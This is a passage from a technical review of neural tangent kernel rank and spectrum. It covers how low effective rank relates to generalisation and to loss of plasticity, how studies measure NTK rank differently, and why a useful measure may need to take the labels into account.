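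The scaling symmetry of ReLU networks would allow a more precise test of whether conditioning affects plasticity. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the eigenvalues of K but not its exact rank or the network's function. In the two-weight network with a = 1 and b = 2, this raises the kernel on the input 1 from 5 to about 400. Rescaling a trained network's units by different amounts before the next task could make its kernel better or worse conditioned without changing the outputs or training data. If plasticity changed with the conditioning, the kernel's spectrum would be a cause of lost plasticity, even though the exact rank stayed the same.

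## Low effective rank as a reason why networks generalise

A kernel with only a few large eigenvalues can help a network that has to learn just one task, although the studies of lost plasticity treat it as a defect. It can help because training may fit the true pattern in the labels long before it fits the errors in them. This happens only if the true pattern lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and the errors lie mostly along the others.

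### Early stopping as a noise filter

Take the kernel with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 again, with a learning rate of 0.1 and outputs that start at zero. Suppose the true targets have a component of size 1 along each of the first two eigenvectors, and errors in the labels add a component of size 1 along each of the last two. After 20 steps, the network has learned most of the signal, fitting almost all of the first component and 88% of the second, but little of the noise, fitting only 18% of the third and 2% of the fourth.

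| Steps | Squared error against the noisy labels | Squared error against the true targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.40 |

The error against the true targets is lowest at exactly 20 steps. Every later step improves the fit to the labels but moves the outputs further from the true targets. If all four eigenvalues were equal, training would fit signal and noise at the same rate, and no stopping time could separate them.

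### Information and nuisance spaces

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, turned this idea into a bound on test error. They choose a cut-off α for the singular values of the Jacobian, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. The eigenvectors of K whose singular values are at least α span the information space, and the rest span the nuisance space. In the example, α = 0.5 puts the first two eigenvectors in the information space.

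Their theorem covers classifiers with one hidden layer of smooth units and fixed random output weights, trained on squared loss. Let y be the column of all the labels and y_N the part of it in the nuisance space. After a suitable number of steps, the share of new examples that the network misclassifies is, with high probability, at most

2|y_N|/√n + (12B√C/√n) (|J_I⁺y| + Γ|y_N|/α) + small terms

Here C is the number of classes, B bounds the first two derivatives of the nonlinearity, and Γ grows with training time. The small terms shrink with more data, longer training and greater width.

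The first term comes from labels that the network has not learned, and the second reflects how far the weights move. In the linear approximation, J_I⁺y is proportional to the smallest weight change that fits the information-space part of the labels. Fitting a label component of size 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes a weight change of length 1/√λ, which is 0.33 for λ = 9 and 10 for λ = 0.01. Labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore need only a small weight change, while fitting noise along those with small eigenvalues moves the weights a long way and can disturb predictions on new inputs.

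Lowering the cut-off moves more of the labels into the information space, but halving it quadruples the number of steps and multiplies the sufficient width by 256. If the suitably scaled cut-off stays constant, a width that grows as log n is enough. The theorem also holds when the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero, where the full-rank convergence proofs give no guarantee.

Clustered data are the best case. Suppose there are three classes of ten clusters each, and all the examples in a cluster are identical. The dataset then has only 30 distinct inputs with three outputs each, so K has rank at most 90 however many examples there are, and the labels lie entirely in the information space. The bound on the error falls as √(90/n), up to a factor that depends on how distinct the cluster centres are. The sufficient width does not depend on n, but is proportional to the eighth power of the number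 of classes times the fourth power of the number of clusters per class, a product of about 66 million here. If the examples within a cluster differ, the theorem requires their spread to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

### Where true and corrupted labels fall

Oymak and colleagues tested the idea on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images from three classes, using ResNet20, a convolutional network with residual connections. The label vector has about 30,000 entries, and they defined the information space as the leading 50 directions. They report ratios of lengths. Squaring these gives the share of the labels' squared length in the information space:

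| Labels | Optimiser | Kernel before training | Kernel after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | SGD | 52% | 97% |
| Correct | Adam | 49% | 99% |
| Half corrupted | SGD | 34% | 56% |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

Some of this alignment is automatic. With three equally common classes, a third of the labels' squared length is a constant that does not depend on the image. The leading eigenvectors of an NTK are usually close to constant shifts of the outputs, so they would capture this constant for any set of labels. If they do so here, the initial kernel's information space contains about 29% of the part that varies with the class, still far more than the 0.17% expected from 50 random directions. This supports the claim that a network's initial kernel is already aligned with realistic labels.

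To corrupt the labels, Oymak and colleagues replaced half of them with a randomly chosen wrong class. The systematic link between image and label then accounts for only 4% of the label vector's squared length, and noise accounts for 62.5%. If the noise were spread evenly over all 30,000 directions, the initial information space would contain about 34.6% of the squared length, and the measured share is 34.5%. The noise therefore fell in the nuisance space simply because that space has nearly all the directions, which makes this result less informative than the finding that the correct labels did not fall there.

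With half the labels corrupted, test error was lowest after about 100 epochs and then rose steadily until training ended at epoch 800, so early stopping would have helped. The rise came from the nuisance space, as in the four-eigenvalue example, while test error in the information space stayed stable.

But the trained kernel had also adapted to the noise. The final information space contained 56% of the corrupted labels' squared length. The constant and systematic parts make up only 37.5%, so at least about 19% must have been noise. A kernel trained for long enough can therefore concentrate on directions that fit the wrong labels.

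The experiment supports the mechanism more than it supports the bound. With the initial kernel and correct labels, the first term of the bound alone would be 1.38, which is uninformative because a misclassification rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also does not cover ResNet20.

### How training concentrates the kernel

The growth from 52% to 97% is part of a wider pattern. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of VGG19, a deep convolutional network, during training on CIFAR-10. They computed a 1,000 × 1,000 kernel from batches of 100 images, with ten outputs per image. Early in training, its entropy effective rank fell to less than 10% of the initial value. The 40 largest eigenvalues grew to account for more than 70% of the trace.

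The largest and average eigenvalues both grew more than a hundredfold by the time the network fitted its training set, but the large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones. The entropy effective rank measures only how evenly the total is spread across the eigenvalues, so it fell even as the network became more sensitive to its weights.

Baratin and colleagues also measured how well the kernel matched the labels. After subtracting averages, their alignment score is

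yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²)

where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm. In the example with four eigenvalues, labels along the first eigenvector would score 0.99 and labels along the second only 0.11. The score rose during training, and for several intermediate layers it exceeded 0.5. It rose faster for 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits than for 1,000 digits with random labels in the same training set.

The clearest link to generalisation came from experiments with label noise. When many labels were random, the effective rank on training examples stayed low while test accuracy improved, then rose again when overfitting began. The alignment was also much higher on test images with correct labels than on training images with noisy ones. These results are consistent with the network learning the shared pattern first and then needing extra directions to memorise exceptions. The link is still a correlation, because the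 same training steps changed both the rank and the fit.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked out why this alignment arises in a simple case. They studied a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a·(Wx), whose kernel is

K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + |a|² x·x′

The target depends on the input only through its component in one direction, β. The data are whitened, meaning rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. If the initial weights are small, the network's outputs barely change at first, but W grows mainly along β. Gradient descent also keeps aaᵀ − WWᵀ constant, which forces the two layers to grow together. The kernel soon becomes proportional to

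(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′

The kernel first aligns with the target function, and after that only its overall scale changes. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment because the kernel aligns before the loss falls appreciably.

The first term has rank 1, but the complete kernel does not. The complete kernel's eigenvalue in the target direction is only twice as large as the others. With L layers instead of two, the same reasoning gives a ratio of L to 1, which fits Baratin and colleagues' observation that alignment is stronger in deeper networks. Training can therefore favour a task without removing the other directions.

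Atanasov and colleagues saw the same sequence in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel aligned with the labels at about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about time 300. Kernel regression closely matched the trained network's predictions with the final kernel but not with the initial one. On data that were not whitened, the kernel's eigenvectors kept rotating while the loss fell, and regression with the final kernel matched the network less closely. The two-phase account is therefore only approximate for ordinary training, because raw images vary far more in some directions than in others.

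### Why leftover error can be harmless

The part of the residual along an eigenvector v with eigenvalue zero does not affect predictions on new inputs, because Kv = 0 implies Jᵀv = 0, so that part contributes nothing to the gradient. If the eigenvalue λ is small but positive, one gradient step with learning rate η on a unit residual along v can change the output on a new input by at most η√λ times the norm of that input's gradient.

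*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) extends this argument to kernels that change during training. It adds up the kernel's effect over the whole run and divides the output directions into a "signal channel", in which training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", in which it did not. Label noise in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, but true signal there is also lost and shows up as a systematic error. In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the test outputs predicted from the training outputs still had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones.

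If K has full rank at the start of training, every direction loses some error and the reservoir is empty. This is usually the case in overparameterised networks, so the exact result is of limited use for them. The argument then depends on some eigenvalues being small rather than zero, and on training stopping before the error in those directions falls much.

Noise can also lie inside the signal channel. Litman and Guo argue that random batches weaken this noise, because a real pattern pushes the weights the same way in each batch while noise pushes them in varying directions. They built an optimiser that updates a weight only when its gradient is consistent enough across a batch. When they fine-tuned a small language model on preference data with 30% of the preferences swapped, accuracy was 64.1% with this optimiser and 56.6% with ordinary training. This is evidence that filtering noise helps,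 but the filter uses the consistency of gradients, not the rank of K.

For kernels that stay fixed, Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, gives a direct link between a concentrated spectrum and the amount of data needed. The effective dimension d measures how slowly the kernel's approximation error falls when one approximates it with more and more functions. The excess error of kernel ridge regression, a regularised form of kernel regression, is then at most of order

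n^(−(2 + d)/(2 + 2d))

apart from an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. To make this bound ten times smaller takes about 10 times as much data if d = 0, 32 times as much if d = 2, and nearly 100 times as much if d is very large. But excess error counts only the error above that of the best function available to the method. A kernel of low dimension can have a small excess error and still predict badly if it suits the target poorly.

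### A kernel concentrated on the wrong directions

Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, show what can happen when the large eigenvalues do not suit the task. Their kernel describes how a gradient step changes all of a network's internal activities, including those at every time step of a recurrent network. It factors as

A (VVᵀ ⊗ I) Aᵀ

The rows of V are the vectors that the weights multiply, such as inputs and hidden activities, and A describes how a change in one activity spreads to the others. The ⊗ I means that the same matrix VVᵀ acts separately on each component of the weights' output. If that output has m components in total, the rank of this global kernel is at most m times the rank of V. A network whose activities follow only a few patterns over time can therefore make only a narrow range of first-order changes.

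In one experiment, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, was trained to reproduce a two-dimensional stimulus after a delay. With a standard initialisation, three patterns over time accounted for 95% of the variation in VVᵀ. When the network had to produce its answer, the input dropped to zero and the hidden activity did too, so the kernel was almost zero for the changes the task required. Stochastic gradient descent learned one of the three target patterns and then stalled.

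A second GRU's initial weights gave it five stable, nonzero states it could stay in after the stimulus ended. Its kernel overlapped with all three target patterns, and it learned the task with the same training method. The first GRU also learned the task when trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales updates using matrices built from past gradients. These results suggest that the first GRU stalled because of its kernel's directions, not because it was unable to represent a solution.

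Adding units did not remove the restriction. When Hazelden and colleagues widened a related recurrent network from 32 to 5,632 units, the effective rank across hidden units kept growing, but the effective rank across time and inputs levelled off near 40. In a small attention model, giving the inputs more dimensions raised the effective rank over time.

They describe a trade-off: low-rank activity makes a network stable and easier to interpret but limits the tasks it can readily learn. Their theory concerns single steps, and they note that many low-rank updates can still add up to a high-rank representation. The GRU experiments measured training loss, so they show that a badly placed low-rank kernel can hurt training, but they don't show whether low rank helps generalisation.

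### Help with one task and harm to the next

The same kernel can help generalisation on one task and harm it on another. Suppose we train the network with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on a new task whose true signal lies along the last two eigenvectors. After 20 steps, 82% and 98% of those components remain unlearned, so stopping early, which kept the network from fitting noise in the first task, now keeps it from learning most of the signal.

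A second version of the bound by Oymak and colleagues applies to a network with any starting weights, including pretrained ones, and uses the residual at the start of training in place of the labels. The bound is small, and pretraining helps, if this residual lies in the information space left by earlier training, but the bound is large if the residual lies in the nuisance space.

Growth in the largest eigenvalue can also slow later training. Suppose training on the first task raises it from 9 to 900 and leaves the other three unchanged. With squared loss, the learning rate must then stay below 2/900. Even at that limit, 1,000 steps leave about 11% of the error component with eigenvalue 1 and 80% of the one with eigenvalue 0.1. Before the change, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 removed almost all of both.

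Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, make the most direct case that good generalisation and lost plasticity have a common cause. They argue that training compresses a network's features into a few directions, which helps on a fixed dataset but tends to make units become duplicates of one another or permanently inactive. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they have the same columns in J, so the second unit adds nothing to the rank of K. They also receive the same gradients, so ordinary gradient descent keeps them identical on every later task. Joudaki and colleagues prove this for a broader class of copied units and confirm it in experiments with SGD and Adam.

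Their proof explains why such a state lasts, but their argument that compression leads to it is less complete. They trained four kinds of network on 40 successive tasks made from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. As training accuracy fell, inactive or duplicate units became more common and the effective rank of the features declined. These results fit the account, but they concern features, whose rank can fall while K keeps full rank.

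Joudaki and colleagues also suggest that plasticity loss is specific to feature learning, because lazy training preserves the initial high-rank structure. Prakash and colleagues' linearised network counts against this, because it lost plasticity even though its Jacobian for given inputs could not change.

Each half of the reconciliation has better evidence than the whole. Baratin and colleagues measured the kernel's concentration and its relation to test accuracy, but only on a single task. Hazelden and colleagues showed that a poor match between kernel and target can stall learning, but the mismatch came from initialisation, not from an earlier task. Neither group tracked one network's kernel as it concentrated on a first task, then measured how much of a second task's residual lay outside the favoured directions and whether that predicted slower learning. It therefore remains a conjecture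 that concentration on one task slows learning on the next. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, similarly concludes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown and that no proposed correlate explains it consistently across settings.

If the conjecture is right, similar tasks should do less harm, because their residuals would already lie mostly along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. But gradual change also keeps the residuals small at each switch, which could protect a network whatever its kernel's rank. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using new tasks with equally large initial residuals and varying only how well those residuals align with the leading eigenvectors.

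## Whether studies that report NTK rank measure the same quantity

NTK ranks are comparable across networks or studies only if they are measured the same way. Researchers use different numbers of examples, different parts of the kernel and different numerical precision, and each of these choices can change the measured rank of the same network.

### The examples in the batch

The rank of K on n examples with C outputs each cannot exceed nC, so a small batch may not reveal that the network itself limits the rank. For example, a linear network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units, one output and no biases has 1,700 weights. The derivative of its output with respect to any weight is a weighted sum of the 64 inputs, so the rank is at most 64 on any dataset. K has full rank on 50 typical examples, but on 1,000 its rank is about 6% of the maximum.

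*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) describes a similar limit in LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, its Jacobian has 500,000 rows but only one column per weight, so its rank is at most about 12% of the number of rows. The linearised LeNet reached a training accuracy of only 42.9%. A version five times as wide has about 1.5 million weights, enough to allow full rank, but reached only 60.5%. On batches of 600 images, the effective rank rose with width but stayed far below 6,000, the number of rows in the Jacobian.

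Repeated inputs add rows to J without raising its rank. Wang and colleagues measured NTK rank on 10,000 inputs from a regression task whose inputs are bit strings. Within a task, some bits are fixed and the other v are random, so there are at most 2ᵛ distinct inputs. With five random bits, the rank could not exceed 32.

In reinforcement learning, the inputs also depend on the environment and the agent's actions. In some of Nisioti and colleagues' navigation tasks, for example, the room size changes between tasks. If a new room gives the agent fewer distinct views, the rank can fall even if the network's response to any given input hasn't changed. Using the same stored inputs at every checkpoint removes this effect.

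### Tolerance and rounding

When inputs are similar but not identical, rounding can make it impossible to recover the exact rank of the kernel K = JJᵀ from its stored entries. For example, if the rows of J are (1, 0) and (1, 0.0001), they are independent, so K has rank 2. The last entry of K is 1.00000001, but single precision keeps only about seven digits and rounds it to 1, so the stored kernel has rank 1. Computing the singular values of J directly avoids this loss because they differ less in size than the eigenvalues of K.

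Software that computes rank also needs a tolerance below which it treats an eigenvalue as zero. By default, the Python library NumPy sets this tolerance to the largest singular value multiplied by the number of rows in the kernel matrix and by the relative spacing of floating-point numbers. For a kernel with 10,000 rows, the tolerance is 0.12% of the largest eigenvalue in single precision and about 2 × 10⁻¹² of it in double precision.

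Numerical precision can change the reported rank from 1 to full rank. For a very deep network with a smooth nonlinearity at the edge of chaos, the limiting kernel on 10,000 examples has one eigenvalue proportional to 10,002 and 9,999 proportional to 2. The smaller eigenvalues are each 0.02% of the largest, so NumPy's default tolerance gives a rank of 1 in single precision and 10,000 in double precision.

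Rounding affects the condition number κ even more, because κ depends on the smallest eigenvalue. *Path-Coordinated Continual Learning with Neural Tangent Kernel-Justified Plasticity* (Shit, 2025) reports that a κ above 10¹¹ signals imminent learning failure and that catastrophic failure occurs above 10²⁴. But rounding errors in double precision are at least about 10⁻¹⁶ of the largest eigenvalue, so a computed κ of 10²⁴ means only that the smallest eigenvalue is indistinguishable from zero.

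### Several outputs

With 10,000 examples and 10 classes, the full kernel of a classifier has 100,000 rows and 10 billion entries, which take up 40 gigabytes in single precision. A kernel for a single output has 100 million entries and takes up 0.4 gigabytes. Computing all the eigenvalues takes time that grows with the cube of the number of rows, so it takes about 1,000 times as long for the full kernel.

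Researchers often use a smaller kernel with one row per example. This can be the kernel of the first output alone or the pseudo-NTK, which is the kernel of the sum of the C outputs divided by √C. To approximate the full kernel, they use a copy of the small kernel for each output and set the entries between different outputs to zero, so the approximation has C times the rank of the small kernel.

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain when this works. Let g(x) be the features in the last hidden layer, W the last layer's weight matrix and Θ(x, x′) the NTK of the features. The block of the full kernel for two examples is then

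K(x, x′) = W Θ(x, x′) Wᵀ + (g(x)·g(x′)) I

At initialisation, the rows of W are independent and have mean zero. In a wide network, the kernel entries that pair different outputs are therefore small, and those that pair an output with itself are nearly equal. For fully connected ReLU networks, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the relative error for a given pair of inputs is of order one over the square root of the width, and they proved a similar bound for the largest eigenvalue.

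"A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel" does not prove that the pseudo-NTK approximates the full kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which determines whether the full kernel has full rank. In one of the paper's convolutional networks, the full kernel's smallest eigenvalue was close to zero, but the pseudo-NTK's stayed above 0.001. The approximation also got worse during training, as measured by its overall size and largest eigenvalue. Yet after 50 epochs, the two kernels gave almost identical regression predictions, so accurate predictions do not show that an approximation has the right rank.

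The single-output kernel and the pseudo-NTK can also give different ranks. Suppose a network has a single weight a and two outputs, a and −a. The full kernel on one example has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1. The kernel of the first output is 1, so the approximation of the full kernel built from it has rank 2. The outputs always sum to zero, so the approximation built from the pseudo-NTK has rank 0.

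For softmax classifiers, the sum of the outputs is an odd choice because it can change without affecting the probabilities. The errors p − y sum to zero for each example, so gradient descent on cross-entropy without weight decay never changes the sum of the rows of W, the last layer's weight matrix. The pseudo-NTK depends on W only through this sum, so it reflects what the earlier layers have learned but not what the last layer has learned.

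Size is a bigger problem for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full kernel for 100 predictions would take up 100 terabytes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) applies a rescaled pseudo-NTK to pretrained language models, but the proof by Mohamadi and colleagues covers only random initial weights, so extending it to pretrained models requires further assumptions.

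Some papers do not report NTK rank for classifiers. Wang and colleagues omitted it for Permuted MNIST because they considered a kernel with several outputs not directly comparable to one with a single output. But their test used checkpoints of the same classifier, whose full kernels can be compared with each other. Memory would have been a greater obstacle, since the full kernel for their 10,000 images and 10 classes has 100,000 rows, and their GPU had 8 gigabytes of memory. Their network also has 99,710 parameters if it includes biases, so the kernel's rank could not have reached 100,000.

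### Cheaper estimates

When a network has fewer weights than outputs to fit, JᵀJ is smaller than K and has the same rank. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, JᵀJ takes about 14 gigabytes in single precision, compared with 1,000 for K. Larger networks need an approximation.

The simplest approximation is to compute K on a random subset of the examples, which gives a lower bound on the full rank. The Nyström method goes further and reconstructs the whole kernel from m of its columns, but the result has rank at most m. Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, use a known bound on its error. If the columns are a uniform random sample and no diagonal entry of K exceeds k, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

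λ_(m+1) + (nk/√m)(2 + ln(1/δ))

where λ_(m+1) is the (m + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of K. An error of size e can move any eigenvalue by up to e, so a count of the eigenvalues above a threshold is reliable only if none lies within e of it.

For 10,000 examples, 100 columns and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 5,000k. The largest eigenvalue of K is at most 10,000k, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about the small eigenvalues. Actual errors can be much smaller, but checking them requires the full kernel. Shin and colleagues also constructed cases in which the Nyström method, with high probability, leaves predictions unchanged but misestimates how much individual training examples contribute to performance.

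Random projection reduces the number of columns of J instead. It multiplies J by a P × s matrix of independent normal numbers with variance 1/s. If K has rank r, the projected kernel almost surely has rank r or s, whichever is smaller. Standard results on random matrices imply that, when s is larger than r, the projection multiplies each nonzero eigenvalue by a factor between roughly

(1 − √(r/s))² and (1 + √(r/s))²

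With s = 100r, the factors lie between 0.81 and 1.21, even for very small eigenvalues. When s is close to r, the lower limit is close to zero, so small eigenvalues can disappear. Projection therefore works best when the rank is far below the number of weights.

### Last-layer features as a stand-in

Some researchers replace K with the Gram matrix of the last-layer features, whose entries are the inner products g(x)·g(x′). These inner products are only the second term in the formula for K(x, x′). *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) gives a layer-by-layer formula for fully connected networks, in which all the other terms come from the earlier layers' weights and biases. As in the single-output case, these terms cannot lower the rank, so the rank of K is at least C times that of the Gram matrix and can be higher.

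For example, adding a bias c to the two-weight network gives f(x) = a·ReLU(bx + c). Let a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0. On the inputs 1 and 2, the only feature has the values 2 and 4, so the Gram matrix has rank 1. The rows of the Jacobian are (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 1), which are independent, so K has rank 2. K can therefore have full rank when the Gram matrix is singular, although it always has full rank when the Gram matrix does.

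Shit used this stand-in to decide how much of a network to leave trainable when learning a sequence of tasks. The method counts the eigenvalues above 1% of the largest, divides by the number of examples, and uses the result as the minimum share of weights to leave trainable, with a floor of 10%. In the experiment the share settled at 10%, so it was determined by the floor rather than the measured rank. The extreme condition numbers also come from the Gram matrix. They could result from having fewer features than examples, which makes the Gram matrix exactly singular even if K has full rank.

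### Changing the parameters

Two researchers can describe the same network with different parameters. Suppose the weights w are a smooth function of new parameters u, with a smooth inverse, and let A be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to u. By the chain rule, the new Jacobian is JA and the new kernel is

K′ = JAAᵀJᵀ

Since A is invertible, JA has the same rank as J, so the exact rank does not change. The eigenvalues generally do.

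In the three-weight example, K has eigenvalues 26.8 and 0.19, so κ is 144. Writing the bias as c = 3u triples the last column of J. The eigenvalues become 41.9 and 1.07, and κ falls to 39. The number of eigenvalues above 1% of the largest rises from one to two, although the network and its outputs are the same.

The inverse has to be smooth too. If c = u³, the derivative of c with respect to u is zero at u = 0, so the last column of J vanishes there and the rank falls to 1.

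Researchers commonly use two such parameterisations. The standard one takes the weights themselves as the parameters, while the NTK parameterisation writes each weight as a parameter divided by the square root of the number of inputs to its layer. For a network with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000 units, switching from the standard to the NTK parameterisation divides the first layer's contribution to K by 10 and the later layers' contributions by 1,000. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) covers such cases by giving each layer's contribution its own weighting factor.

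### Optimisers that follow a different kernel

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix M before updating the weights, a technique known as preconditioning. The weight change is then −ηMJᵀr, and the residual equation becomes

r_new = (I − ηJMJᵀ) r

The kernel that governs training is now JMJᵀ. If M is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, the exact rank of this kernel equals that of K, but its eigenvalues generally differ.

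The difference between the plain and preconditioned kernels can be large. A damped Gauss-Newton method uses M = (JᵀJ + dI)⁻¹, where d is a small positive number, and changes each eigenvalue λ of the kernel to λ/(λ + d). With d = 0.01, the eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.999, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.5, and the condition number κ falls from 900 to 2. A training time estimated from the plain kernel would be far too long for this method. Hazelden and colleagues saw the same effect in practice with a recurrent network that stalled with stochastic gradient descent but learned the task with Shampoo.

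Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so its M is approximately diagonal. It also averages gradients over time, so JMJᵀ describes a single step only roughly. The running averages depend on earlier gradients, so saved weights alone are not enough to calculate this kernel.

Wang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam but tested how well each checkpoint could learn with plain stochastic gradient descent, for which K is the right kernel. Shit trained with Adam on every task, so even the full plain kernel would not have described that training.

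### What a report of NTK rank must state

The following studies all report an effective rank, but for different matrices and with different upper limits:

| Study | Matrix | Highest possible rank | Method of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarin and colleagues | J, 600 images, ten outputs | 6,000 | Entropy of singular values |
| Baratin and colleagues | K, 100 images, ten outputs | 1,000 | Entropy of eigenvalues |
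| Wang and colleagues | K, 10,000 inputs, one output | 2ᵛ for v random bits | 99% of squared eigenvalues |
| Shit | Gram matrix of features | Number of features or examples | Eigenvalues above 1% of the largest |

Even the two entropy measures are not comparable, because one uses the eigenvalues of K and the other uses the singular values of J. For a kernel with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the first gives an effective rank of 1.47 and the second gives 2.40. Lyle and colleagues instead describe how close the kernel's off-diagonal entries are to a low-rank matrix.

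For its NTK rank to be comparable with those in other studies, a paper has to state the number and source of the inputs, how many are distinct, and whether they stay the same across checkpoints. It also has to specify the outputs and layers included, the number of weights and their parameterisation, and any subsampling or projection. For an exact rank, readers need the numerical precision and the tolerance. For an effective rank, they need the formula and whether it applies to J or K. If the rank is meant to predict training, the paper must also name the optimiser and, for an epsilon-rank, the learning rate and number of steps.

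Reporting the NTK rank of a freshly initialised network on the same inputs would help separate the effect of training from that of the data. Publishing all the eigenvalues would let others apply their own threshold or formula. The list takes up less than a megabyte even for a kernel with 100,000 rows.

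## Whether a useful measure must take the labels into account

The NTK depends on a network's inputs and weights but not on the targets, so two tasks with the same inputs and different labels have the same kernel and rank. The network may still learn one task in a single step and make no progress on the other. Wang and colleagues prove this with small networks whose kernels have nearly full rank. They argue that a measure meant to predict learning on a task must use that task's labels.

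### A task outside the range of the kernel

Their regression example has n inputs, each with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. In a case with n = 10, eight hidden units each respond to a different one of inputs 1 to 8, with an activity of ½, and no unit is active on inputs 9 and 10. All the output weights are zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere.

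The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activity of the corresponding hidden unit. The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights are zero because each has an output weight as a factor. K is therefore diagonal, with ¼ in the first eight diagonal entries and 0 in the last two. Its exact rank and its 99% energy rank are both 8.

The target is 1 for input 9, −1 for input 10 and 0 for the others. The network already fits inputs 1 to 8, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. It has errors on inputs 9 and 10, but their rows of J are zero. Every example's gradient is zero, so neither full-batch nor stochastic gradient descent ever changes the weights, whatever the learning rate.

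If the two nonzero targets belong to inputs 1 and 2 instead, the same network learns the task in one step:

| Quantity | Targets on inputs 1 and 2 | Targets on inputs 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank of K | 8 | 8 |
| 99% energy rank of K | 8 | 8 |
| Trace of K | 2 | 2 |
| Average eigenvalue, weighted by the residual | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared error removed by one step with η = 4 | 100% | 0% |

The weighted average in the table is rᵀKr/|r|². It weights each eigenvalue by the share of the squared residual that lies along its eigenvector.

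Wang and colleagues compare the stuck network with one whose hidden weights are random and whose output weights are also zero. If the random network is wide enough, its kernel is close to a multiple of the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which has full rank. They prove that one gradient step then removes almost all the loss with high probability. For 100 inputs, the energy rank is 98 for the stuck network and 1 for a sufficiently wide random network, so it puts the two in the wrong order.

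The proof uses a learning rate of (n + 1)/λ_max, well above the stability limit of 2/λ_max. With ten inputs, a second step at the same rate would multiply any error shared by all the outputs by about −10. At the stable rate 1/λ_max, the random network would still learn, so the contrast holds, but it would not learn in one step. Removing 99% of the loss would take about 25 steps if K stayed fixed.

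### When the missing direction is the label vector

For classification, Wang and colleagues choose the hidden activities so that the only missing direction is the one needed to fit the labels. Half the inputs belong to class 1 and half to class 0. The column s has 1 for each input in class 1 and −1 for each input in class 0. The output weights are zero again, and Ks = 0. With ten inputs, K has the eigenvalue 1 once, ¼ eight times and 0 once, so its exact rank and energy rank are both 9.

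Because the outputs are zero, the network gives both classes a probability of ½, and the error p − y equals −½s. The full-batch gradient is therefore zero, and the loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training on mini-batches can change this network's weights. The gradients of the individual examples are not zero and cancel only when averaged over the whole dataset, so the proof does not cover stochastic gradient descent, as Wang and colleagues note. The first mini-batch step changes only the output weights, and it cannot reduce the loss on the whole dataset. With the hidden weights fixed, that loss is a convex function of the output weights, and its gradient is zero when the output weights are all zero, so the loss starts at its minimum. Once some output weights are nonzero, the next step can change the hidden weights, and therefore K.

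### The exception for kernels of full rank

Both examples need a kernel without full rank. For squared loss, the convergence proofs already used the fact that a full-rank kernel allows a zero gradient only at a perfect fit. The same inequality holds for other losses if g, the column of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, replaces r:

|Jᵀg|² = gᵀKg ≥ λ_min |g|²

For cross-entropy, g is p − y, which is never zero because softmax probabilities do not reach 0 or 1. A network with a full-rank kernel therefore cannot get stuck in this way on any set of labels.

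*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) bases a general theory of training on the squared-loss version of this inequality. It also gives a rough argument for why rank-deficient kernels should be rare in overparameterised networks. For a smooth network with P weights and n outputs, counting parameters suggests that K lacks full rank only on a set with P − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the weight space.

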